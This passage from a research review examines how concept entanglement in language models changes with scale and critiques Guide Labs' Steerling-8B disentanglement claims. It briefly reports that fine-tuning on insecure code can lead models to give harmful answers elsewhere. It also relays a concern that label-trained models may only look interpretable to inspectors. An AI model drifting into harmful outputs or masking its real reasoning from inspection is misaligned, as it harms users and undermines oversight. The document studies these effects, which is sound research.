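Reports of the opposite trend for tokens and parts of speech come from different models. Conklin and Smith (2024), in *Representations as Language*, trained three sizes of a small transformer to translate sentences into formal expressions such as database queries. Conklin's later study also examined BERT models in which only the width or only the number of layers varied. The results for separation were as follows:

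| Models | What increased | Tokens | Bigrams and trigrams | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million to 12 billion parameters | Width and depth | No trend stated in the text | More separate | Not measured |
| BERT with 12 layers | Width, 128 to 768 | Less separate | More separate | Not measured |
| BERT with a width of 768 | Layers, 2 to 12 | Less separate | No clear effect | Not measured |
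| Small translation models | Width, 64 to 256 | Less separate | More separate (bigrams only) | Less separate |

Both of these opposite trends probably occur because larger models put more context into each word's vector. Suppose a small model gives "bank" nearly the same vector everywhere, while a larger one places it near "shore" after "river" and near "fund" after "savings". In the larger model, "river bank" and "savings bank" are easier to tell apart, but the region for "bank" is wider and overlaps with those of other words. The larger model is therefore less entangled if the labels are bigrams and more entangled if they are single words.

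Training has a similar effect to size. As BERT trains, tokens separate quickly at first, then begin to overlap again while bigrams and trigrams grow more distinct. Larger models may simply get further through this process in the same number of steps. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found that the geometry of OLMo and Pythia models passes through three phases rather than changing steadily in one direction. Two models trained on the same number of tokens could therefore be in different phases, and comparing their final checkpoints would then mix the effect of size with that of training progress.

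The BERT comparison is the most informative about width because nothing else about the architecture changes. But it measures bigrams, and we can't infer from its scores whether concepts like sentiment or formality overlap less. The scores also depend on angles and on how the coordinates divide into pieces, both of which can differ between models with identical predictions. More separation is not always better. Among 25 BERT models that differed only in their random seed, those whose bigrams and trigrams were more separate did slightly worse at sentiment classification after fine-tuning (correlation −0.20).

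### Distances and predictions

Another approach is to test whether a layer's geometry suits the model's predictions. Xu, in *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, compared the distances between a layer's vectors with the subspace that the unembedding reads. In seven Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and three models from other families, the intermediate layers matched this subspace better than they matched random subspaces of the same size, by 9 to 24 standard deviations at the peak.

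Models with a width of 1,024 or less gradually lost this alignment in their late layers during training, even as their loss fell. Models with a width of 2,048 or more kept it. Width is a more likely cause than depth, because the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model is twice as wide as the 410-million-parameter one but has fewer layers.

This alignment does not correspond to any of the five senses of entanglement. A layer could match the unembedding's subspace perfectly and still represent sentiment and formality along overlapping directions. Xu also found that the small models still had the underlying structure, but a few dominant directions had moved away from the unembedding's subspace and masked it. Removing those directions restored the alignment. Small and large models may therefore differ mainly in a handful of high-variance directions, and any distance-based measure is sensitive to such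 directions.

In November 2026 Xu rewrote the paper with a different focus, and the new abstract makes no claim about scale. The new version, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026), gives a reason to distrust distances. Its experiments change the final vector within the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. These changes move the logits less than random changes of the same length but alter the prediction several times as much.

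This happens because a prediction usually depends on small differences between a few plausible tokens. After a sentence about pouring milk, "cup" and "glass" may both be likely, and a small change in the difference between their logits can change which ranks first. Xu found this effect in all ten models tested, from 70 million to 8 billion parameters. Two models can therefore look similar when measured by distance but differ in directions that matter for their output.

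Other aspects of geometry show no general trend with size. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measures how closely the distances between a prompt's tokens resemble distances along the branches of a tree. Parameter count alone predicted this resemblance poorly, and whether it rose or fell with size depended on the kind of text. In a comparison of mathematical language models, the distances in the 7-billion-parameter version were less tree-like in every domain, most of all on programming problems. The effect of size also varied between layers, so a result from the final layer may not hold for others.

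### Rare tasks and interference during training

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) examine a different kind of interference, between the updates that different tasks make to the same parameters. They argue that small models fail to learn rare tasks because updates from common tasks keep overwriting what the models have learned.

In their simplified theory, a network of width N learns a mixture of tasks, each of which needs several features. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by the feature's strength within that task. They prove that the best network keeps the N features with the highest utility. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data, a rare one makes up 5%, and the features of each have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, while the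 rare task's strongest feature has a utility of 0.05. A network of width 4 therefore learns nothing about the rare task, whereas one of width 5 learns its strongest feature.

In this theory the features of different tasks are orthogonal by assumption, so the larger network contains more features without separating them any better. A disentanglement score that doesn't account for missing concepts would be the same for both networks.

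To test the theory on language models, the researchers trained OLMo models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on ordinary text with artificial tasks mixed in. One task was to compare two tokens according to a hidden order of 100 tokens, and the other was modular addition. All the models had 16 layers except the smallest, which had 8, so nearly all the growth was in width. The researchers controlled how often each task appeared, from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches.

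Larger models learned the rarer versions of the tasks and did better on examples they had not seen. Huang and colleagues found the features that solved each task in models that had clearly learned it, then measured how far the other models contained them. For the comparison task, this feature was a single direction along which the tokens lay in order. Larger models acquired the features faster, but so did models of a fixed size that saw the task more often, so adding examples can sometimes replace adding parameters.

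The gradients also interfered less in larger models. Every 100 batches, the researchers gave each model 100 examples of the comparison task and measured the cosine between the gradient from ordinary text and the gradient that would improve performance on the task. The cosine was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and almost exactly zero (± 0.02) in the 1-billion-parameter model. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the similarity in the small model to random collisions, which get weaker as dimensions are added, like the overlaps between random concept directions. We would expect the spread to fall from 0.09 to 0.02 if the number of dimensions grew about twentyfold.

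Fewer collisions help even if they come only from extra dimensions, because the model can then retain what it learned from one rare example until the next. But low interference during learning does not guarantee that the final features are disentangled. A model could learn two concepts without interference and still use one to compute the other. The paper acknowledges that it did not test larger models or models trained for much longer than usual.

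### Replacing a concept in Gemma 2

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) is the only study here that compares interventions across sizes. It uses Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters. Its puzzles involve an intermediate step that the prompt never mentions. For example, after "Sydney, Canberra" and "Nantes, Paris", the model should follow "Oshawa" with "Ottawa". It could do this by first identifying Oshawa's country as Canada, or by some shortcut from the city to the capital.

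The researchers tested what selected attention heads represent by copying their outputs from one prompt to another. Suppose the original prompt asks for the capital of a British city's country, and the other asks for the telephone code of a Swiss university's country. If the copied outputs represent only the country, the answer should change from London to Bern. If they also represent the kind of answer, it should shift towards the Swiss telephone code.

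In the 27-billion-parameter model, one pair of heads in layer 24 had a particularly strong effect. When the researchers copied the pair's output from telephone-code prompts to capital-city prompts, the capital of the country in the telephone-code prompt was among the model's ten most likely answers at least 73% of the time and was the most likely answer more than 40% of the time. Without the intervention, that capital usually ranked in the hundreds or thousands. The outputs of these heads were also similar for prompts about the same country, even when the prompts named different kinds of places or required different facts. This is good evidence that the larger model can change the country separately from the kind of answer.

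The 2-billion-parameter model had a weaker and noisier version of the same mechanism, but it was much less accurate on the puzzles. A model that often fails to work out the country has no clean representation of it to copy, so the comparison can't separate the effect of entanglement from that of ability. In the 27-billion-parameter model, adding examples to the prompt increased accuracy, the causal effect of the heads and the separation between countries together, with no change in model size. A fairer test would give the larger model few enough examples to match the smaller one's accuracy.

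Google also trained the larger model on far more text and trained the smaller one to imitate a larger model. Comparing the two therefore cannot show how separation changes with parameter count.

### What behaviour could reveal

In 2025 Akarsh Kumar and colleagues hypothesised that ordinary training tends to scatter a single concept across unconnected parts of a network and to mix unrelated concepts together. They called this fractured entangled representation. They compared small networks trained to draw a picture with networks that drew the same picture but that people had evolved by choosing among random variations. The evolved networks were much more orderly inside. This is a reason to doubt that better outputs bring better internal organisation, but the networks were too small to show whether the problem shrinks or grows with scale.

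Fine-tuning could provide a test on language models. Training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour elsewhere. For example, training on insecure code can lead to harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers could fine-tune models of several sizes until they improve equally on the narrow task, then compare the unintended changes. None of the studies above did this, and the unlearning experiment in the previous section used models of only one size.

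Even a clear trend in such a test would be hard to interpret. If larger models changed more, the reason could be that they entangle insecure code with harmful advice, or that they have a well-separated general concept of harmful behaviour, which the training strengthens as a whole. Intervening on that concept alone could distinguish the two explanations. If the second is right, the intervention should reproduce the unintended changes and leave unrelated abilities intact.

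### Comparing the results sense by sense

The studies differ in what they hold constant as well as in what they measure:

| Study | Sizes | What it measures | Width separated from depth | Same training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dravid and colleagues | About 100 million to 30 billion parameters | Shared neurons | No | Within Pythia |
| Conklin, Pythia | 14 million to 12 billion parameters | Overlap between regions | No | Yes |
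| Conklin, BERT | Widths of 128 to 768, 2 to 12 layers | Overlap between regions | Yes | Yes |
| Conklin and Smith | Widths of 64 to 256 | Overlap between regions | Yes | Yes |
| Xu | 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (Pythia) | Alignment with the unembedding | Partly | Within Pythia |
| Huang and colleagues | 4 million to 4 billion parameters | Presence of features, gradient interference | Mostly | Yes |
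| *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* | 2 billion and 27 billion parameters | Effects of intervention | No | No |

None of these studies compares models of equal capability. The saved checkpoints of the Pythia models would make this possible, since an early checkpoint of a large model can have the same loss as a finished small one. If the large model separated concepts better at equal loss, better prediction could not explain the difference.

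The evidence suggests that the recurring neurons become more selective as models grow, though their shrinking share leaves some doubt about this. The remaining neurons, which are far more numerous, do not become more selective. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that larger models learn rarer features, because when a model learns more features, more of them share neurons.

Whether geometric overlap rises or falls with model size depends on the labels. Phrases become more separate in wider models, while single words and parts of speech become less separate in the models researchers have measured. Overlap between unembeddings also falls with width (see the section on superposition), but only at about the rate expected by chance. No study here measures the angles between directions for the same list of abstract concepts at several model sizes, using an inner product that makes those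 angles comparable.

The evidence on side effects of intervention is thin and mixed. Replacing a country works better in the larger Gemma 2 model, but Mueller and colleagues found no consistent advantage in steering Gemma-2-2B over the much smaller Pythia-70M. These results are compatible because they concern different concepts, methods and model sizes. To establish a trend, researchers would need full effect matrices for several model sizes from one family, with interventions of equal strength on the target.

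None of these studies tests the other two senses, mixed coordinates and statistical dependence. Mixed coordinates matter little in the residual stream, but statistical dependence would be worth testing among texts that share a concept's value.

All of this evidence also comes from models much smaller than today's leading ones. In 2025 Conklin noted that leading models already exceeded 400 billion parameters. That is more than 13 times the size of the largest models in the neuron study, about 15 times the larger Gemma 2 model and 100 times the largest OLMo model that Huang and colleagues trained. Many current models also use only some of their parameters for each token, while the language models in these studies all use every parameter. A power law that holds up to 30 billion parameters may continue beyond that, but the change Xu found between widths of 1,024 and 2,048 shows that trends among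 small models can stop or reverse.

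## A model trained on labelled concepts: the Steerling scaling result

The models in the previous section learned from ordinary text, so nothing in their training specified which concepts they should separate. The company Guide Labs instead labels its training text with concepts and builds those concepts into the network. In a technical report that the company first released in June 2026, Madsen and colleagues conclude that such models become more disentangled as they scale. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) presents a platform that runs on the largest of these models, Steerling-8B, so Guide Labs has a commercial interest in the result.

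The claim about disentanglement depends mainly on one score, which measures linear dependence between two groups of concepts. Training directly minimises this score, and its value also depends on the width of the network.

### How the labels came about

Madsen and colleagues split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages. A language model tagged each passage with phrases describing its subject, purpose and tone, producing about 14 million distinct tags. The researchers grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent ones, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then learned to assign the concepts to passages and labelled a corpus of about 1.5 trillion tokens.

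For Steerling, the "true" value of a concept is whatever the labelling model assigns, and these labels are meaningful but noisy. A language model rated how strongly the assigned concepts were present in new passages, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central), and the average was 2.94. In a separate study, people who saw only the words most typical of a concept found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases. They rated the machine-written names slightly above names that other people had written (3.98 against 3.50 out of 5).

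### How the network splits its representation

Most language models multiply their final representation h directly by the unembeddings. Steerling first writes it as a sum of three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

The known part k is the sum of one learned vector per labelled concept, each multiplied by an activation between 0 and 1. The discovered part u is the same kind of sum over 101,196 unlabelled concepts, and ε is the remainder. In the finished model, at most 32 labelled and 128 discovered concepts are active for any token. Each active concept adds a definite amount to every logit. For example, if "formal tone" has an activation of 0.9 and its vector has an inner product of 2 with the unembedding of "regards", the concept adds 1.8 to that token's logit.

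Training minimises the sum of four losses:

- The language modelling loss penalises wrong predictions of tokens. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one.
- The concept loss penalises wrong predictions about which labelled concepts occur in a passage.
- The reconstruction loss pushes u towards what is left of h after subtracting the vectors of the concepts that the labels list.
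- The independence loss penalises correlation between k and u.

The last two losses adjust only the part of the network that produces u. Early in training, the network often uses the true labels in place of its own concept activations, which is meant to limit concept leakage.

Because ε is defined as whatever is left over, the three parts always add up to h. Moving a vector from k to ε would therefore leave every prediction unchanged, so the predictions alone do not determine the split. The split has to come from the labels, the other losses, and a rule that randomly drops ε during training so that the network cannot rely on it too heavily.

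Steerling-8B's design gives each concept its own activation, but it does not prevent the concepts' vectors from overlapping. Madsen and colleagues write that the design avoids superposition because each concept has its own vector, but 33,732 vectors cannot all be orthogonal in the model's 4,096 dimensions. The 101,196 discovered concepts are even more crowded because the researchers, to save memory, built all their vectors from the same 256 directions. By the Welch bound, the typical (root-mean-square) cosine between these vectors is at least 0.06.

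### What the independence score measures

Suppose we run the model on m tokens. Let Φ be a table with one row per token and one column for each of the d coordinates of the known part, with each column's average subtracted. Let Ψ be the same table for the discovered part. The independence score is

‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (d²(m − 1)),

where ‖ΨᵀΦ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of ΨᵀΦ. Dividing ΨᵀΦ by m − 1 gives the covariances between the coordinates of the two parts. The score therefore equals m − 1 times the average squared covariance, and lower values are better.

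Of the five senses of entanglement, this score measures statistical dependence, and only the linear kind. Like linear CKA, it also penalises accurate representations when labelled and discovered concepts occur together in the text.

More importantly, the score doesn't measure whether the labelled concepts are separated from each other. Suppose sentiment and formality had the same vector. The known part would contain only the sum of their activations, and no later computation could recover either one from it. The score could still be as low as possible if the discovered part were unrelated to that sum.

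Madsen and colleagues chose a linear measure because the output layer is linear. If k and u are uncorrelated, their contributions to any logit are uncorrelated too. This property is useful for measuring how much each part contributes to a model's predictions, but it is much narrower than the claim that human-understandable concepts become more separate from one another.

Since the score is also one of the training losses, a low value on new text mainly shows that the training worked and generalised. Larger models often reach lower values of their training loss. Madsen and colleagues do not report a version trained without the independence loss, so we cannot tell how much of the separation would have appeared without it. Nor can we compare against standard models, because the score requires known and discovered parts, which they don't have.

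### The scaling fits

The researchers trained autoregressive models, which predict the next token, and diffusion models, each with and without the concept layer. The main networks had between 9 million and 5.7 billion parameters, with widths from 320 to 3,840 and between 6 and 24 layers. For each compute budget, they compared four to six model sizes and trained the smaller models on more tokens.

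The paper describes its sweeps as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets it lists for models with the concept layer run from 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of only 31. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times the largest of these budgets, so predicting its scores from the sweeps requires a long extrapolation.

The simpler of the two fits uses only training compute C:

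score = e + A·C^(−β).

The other separates the number of parameters P from the number of training tokens D:

score = e + A_P·P^(−α) + A_D·D^(−β).

In both, e is the value that the score would approach with unlimited scale. The results for the independence score were as follows:

| Models and fit | R² | Limit e (90% interval) | Prediction at 8 billion parameters | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, compute only | 0.75 | 0 (0 to 3.69) | 2.16 | 1.55 |
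| Diffusion, parameters and tokens | 0.94 | 0 (0 to 1.91) | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Autoregressive, compute only | 0.51 | 1.31 (0 to 1.31) | 1.55 | Not trained |
| Autoregressive, parameters and tokens | 0.62 | 1.35 (0 to 2.09) | None given | Not trained |

In the compute-only fit for diffusion models, the score falls from about 15 at the smallest budget to about 7 at the largest. Steerling-8B did better than this fit predicted, but about two and a half times worse than the parameters-and-tokens fit predicted. Guide Labs' August summary, *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), reports only the favourable comparison, even though it recommends the parameters-and-tokens fit as more informative. That fit does explain the small models' scores much better.

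The sweep provides good evidence that the score falls within the range tested, but only weak evidence about what happens in larger models. An e of 3.69 would mean that no model of this kind could score below 3.69, while an e of 0 would let the score keep falling indefinitely. The interval for the compute-only fit includes both values. It comes from resampling the errors of the fit, not from repeating the training runs with different seeds, so it may understate the uncertainty.

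### Could width explain the fall?

The following calculation, which does not come from Madsen and colleagues, shows how the score would change if the network became wider but the two parts stayed as redundant as before.

Suppose every coordinate has a variance of 1 and is independent of the other coordinates in the same part. If the two parts are unrelated, sampling error alone gives the estimated covariances an average square of 1/(m − 1), as it did for CKA, so the score is about 1. If the two parts are identical, d of the d² pairs of coordinates have a covariance of 1. These pairs add (m − 1)/d to the score, which becomes about (m − 1)/d + 1. With m − 1 = 10,000, the scores are:

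| Relationship between the two parts | d = 1,000 | d = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1 | 1 |
| Identical | 11 | 3.5 |
| Identical, with all activations 20% smaller | 4.5 | 1.4 |

In the middle row, the discovered part repeats everything in the known part at both widths, but the wider network scores less than a third as high as the narrower one. The second problem, shown in the bottom row, is that the score depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying both parts by s multiplies their covariances by s² and the score by s⁴, but leaves the correlations unchanged. Shrinking all the activations by 8% would lower a score of 2.16 to 1.55.

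The 256 shared directions could make the effect of width stronger. The discovered part can fill 256 of the 320 dimensions in the narrowest network but only 256 of 3,840 in the widest. Suppose it copies the known part exactly along those directions, each with a variance of 1. The discovered part would then be entirely redundant in both networks, but with the same number of tokens, the score would fall from about 26 at the smallest width to 0.24 at the largest.

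Unlike in this calculation, the coordinates of real activations are correlated, and some vary far more than others. If the dependence lies in a few directions whose variance grows with width, the score need not fall. The calculation therefore shows a possible confound, but it does not show that the reported result is wrong.

Still, the confound would produce the pattern Guide Labs reports. In the parameters-and-tokens fit, the independence score improves mainly with parameter count. The August summary suggests a geometric reason, that a larger representation has more room for both groups of concepts. But width grew with parameter count in these experiments, so a score that fell only because width increased would also appear to improve with model size.

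The appendices to the technical report compare different training schedules, architectural choices and ways of estimating the language modelling loss. They contain no control for width or activation size, and no null baseline. They also omit the number of tokens used for each score, which matters because the score grows with that number when the parts are dependent. Dividing by the variances within each part, as CKA does, would remove the effect of activation size. Shuffling the discovered parts among tokens would show the score expected by chance at each width.

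### The effect of the training stage

The score also depends heavily on when and how the researchers measured it. The figure of 1.55 is for one of three versions of Steerling-8B, all with the same number of parameters. The model scored 1.91 after its main training on 1.2 trillion tokens, 1.55 after a further 150 billion tokens of "mid-training", and 2.86 after training to follow instructions.

The score stayed low for about the first two thirds of the main training run, then rose sharply to a peak of around 2.7. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to two simultaneous schedules. One increased the share of hidden tokens the model had to fill in, and the other made it rely less on the true labels and more on its own concept activations. For a model of fixed size, more training therefore made the score worse.

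Mid-training then changed the independence loss by adding a term for dependence between k and the remainder. It also limited the number of active concepts, dropped the remainder more often, and used more code and mathematics. Any of these changes could have lowered the score. They also mean that Steerling-8B differed from the small models in more than size, which is another reason for caution about the extrapolation.

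The small models went through a shorter final stage, in which the learning rate fell to zero and the network switched to relying on its own activations. Among the diffusion models, this stage alone reduced the score by a factor of 3 to 10, from between 30 and 80 to between 5 and 20. Compute explained only 14% of the variance in the score before this stage and about 80% afterwards. The trend therefore appears only in models that have completed the stage. The stage also changed the score at least as much as the entire range of compute in the sweep did.

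### What the other three scores add

Madsen and colleagues report three other scores, all of which improved with compute. They predicted Steerling-8B's results on these scores more accurately than its independence score, but none of the three measures separation among labelled concepts.

Steerling-8B had a concept loss of 0.002 on new passages. This value does not show by itself how well the model detects concepts, because almost all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage. The labelling model assigned about eight concepts per passage in a held-out test. If other passages have about as many, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability of 8 in 33,732 would have a loss of about 0.002, the same as the reported value to three decimal places. Using each concept's own frequency instead would lower the loss further.

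Concept contribution measures how much of each logit comes from concepts rather than from the remainder. It is the sum of the absolute contributions of k and u, divided by the sum of the absolute contributions of all three parts. Steerling-8B scored 0.88. The score counts discovered concepts along with labelled ones, so it does not measure how much depends on the labelled concepts. It can also be high when k and u cancel. If k contributes 5 to a logit, u contributes −5 and the remainder contributes 1, the score is 10/11, or about 0.91, even though the final logit comes entirely from the remainder.

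The third score is more independent of the training objective, because no loss rewards it directly. For a sample of labelled concepts, a language model judged whether the tokens that each concept's vector promotes most strongly match the concept's name. The average for Steerling-8B was 3.77 out of 5, and the score improved mainly with the number of training tokens, not with model size. The score is good evidence that the vectors acquire the intended meanings, but two vectors can both match their names and still overlap.

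### Why the result does not conflict with the theory

The impossibility theorem concerns learners trained only on unlabelled data. Guide Labs supplies labels for tens of thousands of concepts, so a finding that its models separate those concepts would not contradict the theorem. It also would not show that ordinary language models, which receive no such labels, separate concepts better as they get larger.

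Shu and colleagues proved that labelling a concept can ensure that an activation tracks it, but cannot ensure that changing the activation leaves everything else unchanged. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes the model's representations as disentangled "by construction". The construction guarantees a separate activation and vector for each labelled concept, but experiments have to establish whether each one carries only its own concept.

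The discovered concepts have no labels. The same post argues that researchers cannot recover a unique set of concepts from an ordinary model's activations, because the activations can be divided in infinitely many ways. This argument also applies to Steerling's discovered part, since the reconstruction loss constrains the sum u, but many sets of vectors and activations could give the same sum. Limiting how many concepts are active may reduce this freedom, as it can for sparse autoencoders. Guide Labs found that the discovered concepts often have recognisable themes, such as British spelling or typing errors. Comparing several training runs would show whether training reliably produces the same ones.

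### Do the concepts affect what the model does?

In *simulus shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, the user simulus objected that training a network to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The user compared this to "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it, and asked interpretability researchers for their views. The copy on the mirror site GreaterWrong, *Steerling-8B*, shows no replies.

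Adding a concept's vector does change the output, so the strong version of this objection is wrong. Madsen and colleagues tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model gave each continuation two scores from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept and one for quality. After the main training run, steering raised the average concept score from 0.03 to 1.07, while naming and describing the concept in the prompt gave 0.91. The quality score was 0.97 with steering and 1.59 with the prompt. About a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. During mid-training, the researchers trained the model to respond to steering, after which the concept score was 1.25 and the quality score 1.06.

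A weaker version of the objection still holds. The output depends on h, and the remainder absorbs any error in the other two parts. If the model assigned a concept an activation of 0.3 instead of 0.9, the remainder would change to compensate and the prediction would stay the same. A list of the concepts that contributed most to a prediction is therefore an exact account of one way to divide up the logit, but it does not by itself show that the model used those concepts to make the prediction. Testing that requires an intervention, and the steering test measured only the target concept and text quality, not side effects on other concepts.

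Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to use Steerling's concepts to correct mistakes. They gave Steerling-8B 400 descriptions of patients, 144 of which involved a medical hazard. They probably used the mid-trained version, which Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) had announced in February. It detected 51 of the hazards. For the 132 hazards in cases that a physician had written, the researchers then changed the activations of the 20 concepts most associated with each kind of hazard. As a control, they did the same with random concepts:

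| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected (of 85) | Correct detections lost (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Set hazard concepts to zero | 17 | 25 |
| Set hazard concepts to high values typical of correct detections | 19 | 24 |
| Set random concepts to zero | 26 | 29 |

The effects of the hazard concepts and the random concepts did not differ significantly (p = 0.84). At every strength tested, the intervention undid at least as many correct detections as it added. It clearly failed as a way to correct errors, but several things besides entanglement could explain this.

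Steerling-8B could barely do the task. It flagged 35% of the hazards and about 30% of the harmless cases, so its concepts may have contained little useful information about danger. Basu and colleagues describe the concept library as medical, but Guide Labs classifies only 8% of the concepts as medicine.

Chance may also explain many of the changes. The original answers came from random sampling, so even a small disturbance could produce a different answer. If an intervention replaced every answer with a new random one at the original detection rate of 36%, we would expect about 30 corrections and 30 losses. The random concepts produced 26 corrections and 29 losses. Repeating the test with several random seeds and no intervention would show how many answers change by chance.

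In the same study, Basu and colleagues tested an ordinary language model, Qwen 2.5 7B. A linear probe on its activations distinguished hazardous from harmless cases almost perfectly (AUC 0.98), but the model itself detected only 45% of the hazards. The best steering method corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and lost 4 of 65 correct detections. This was better than Steerling's result, but the models also differed in training, ability and steering method. The study included only one size of each model and did not measure effects on other concepts, so it tests how useful Steerling's concepts are, not whether they become more separate with scale.
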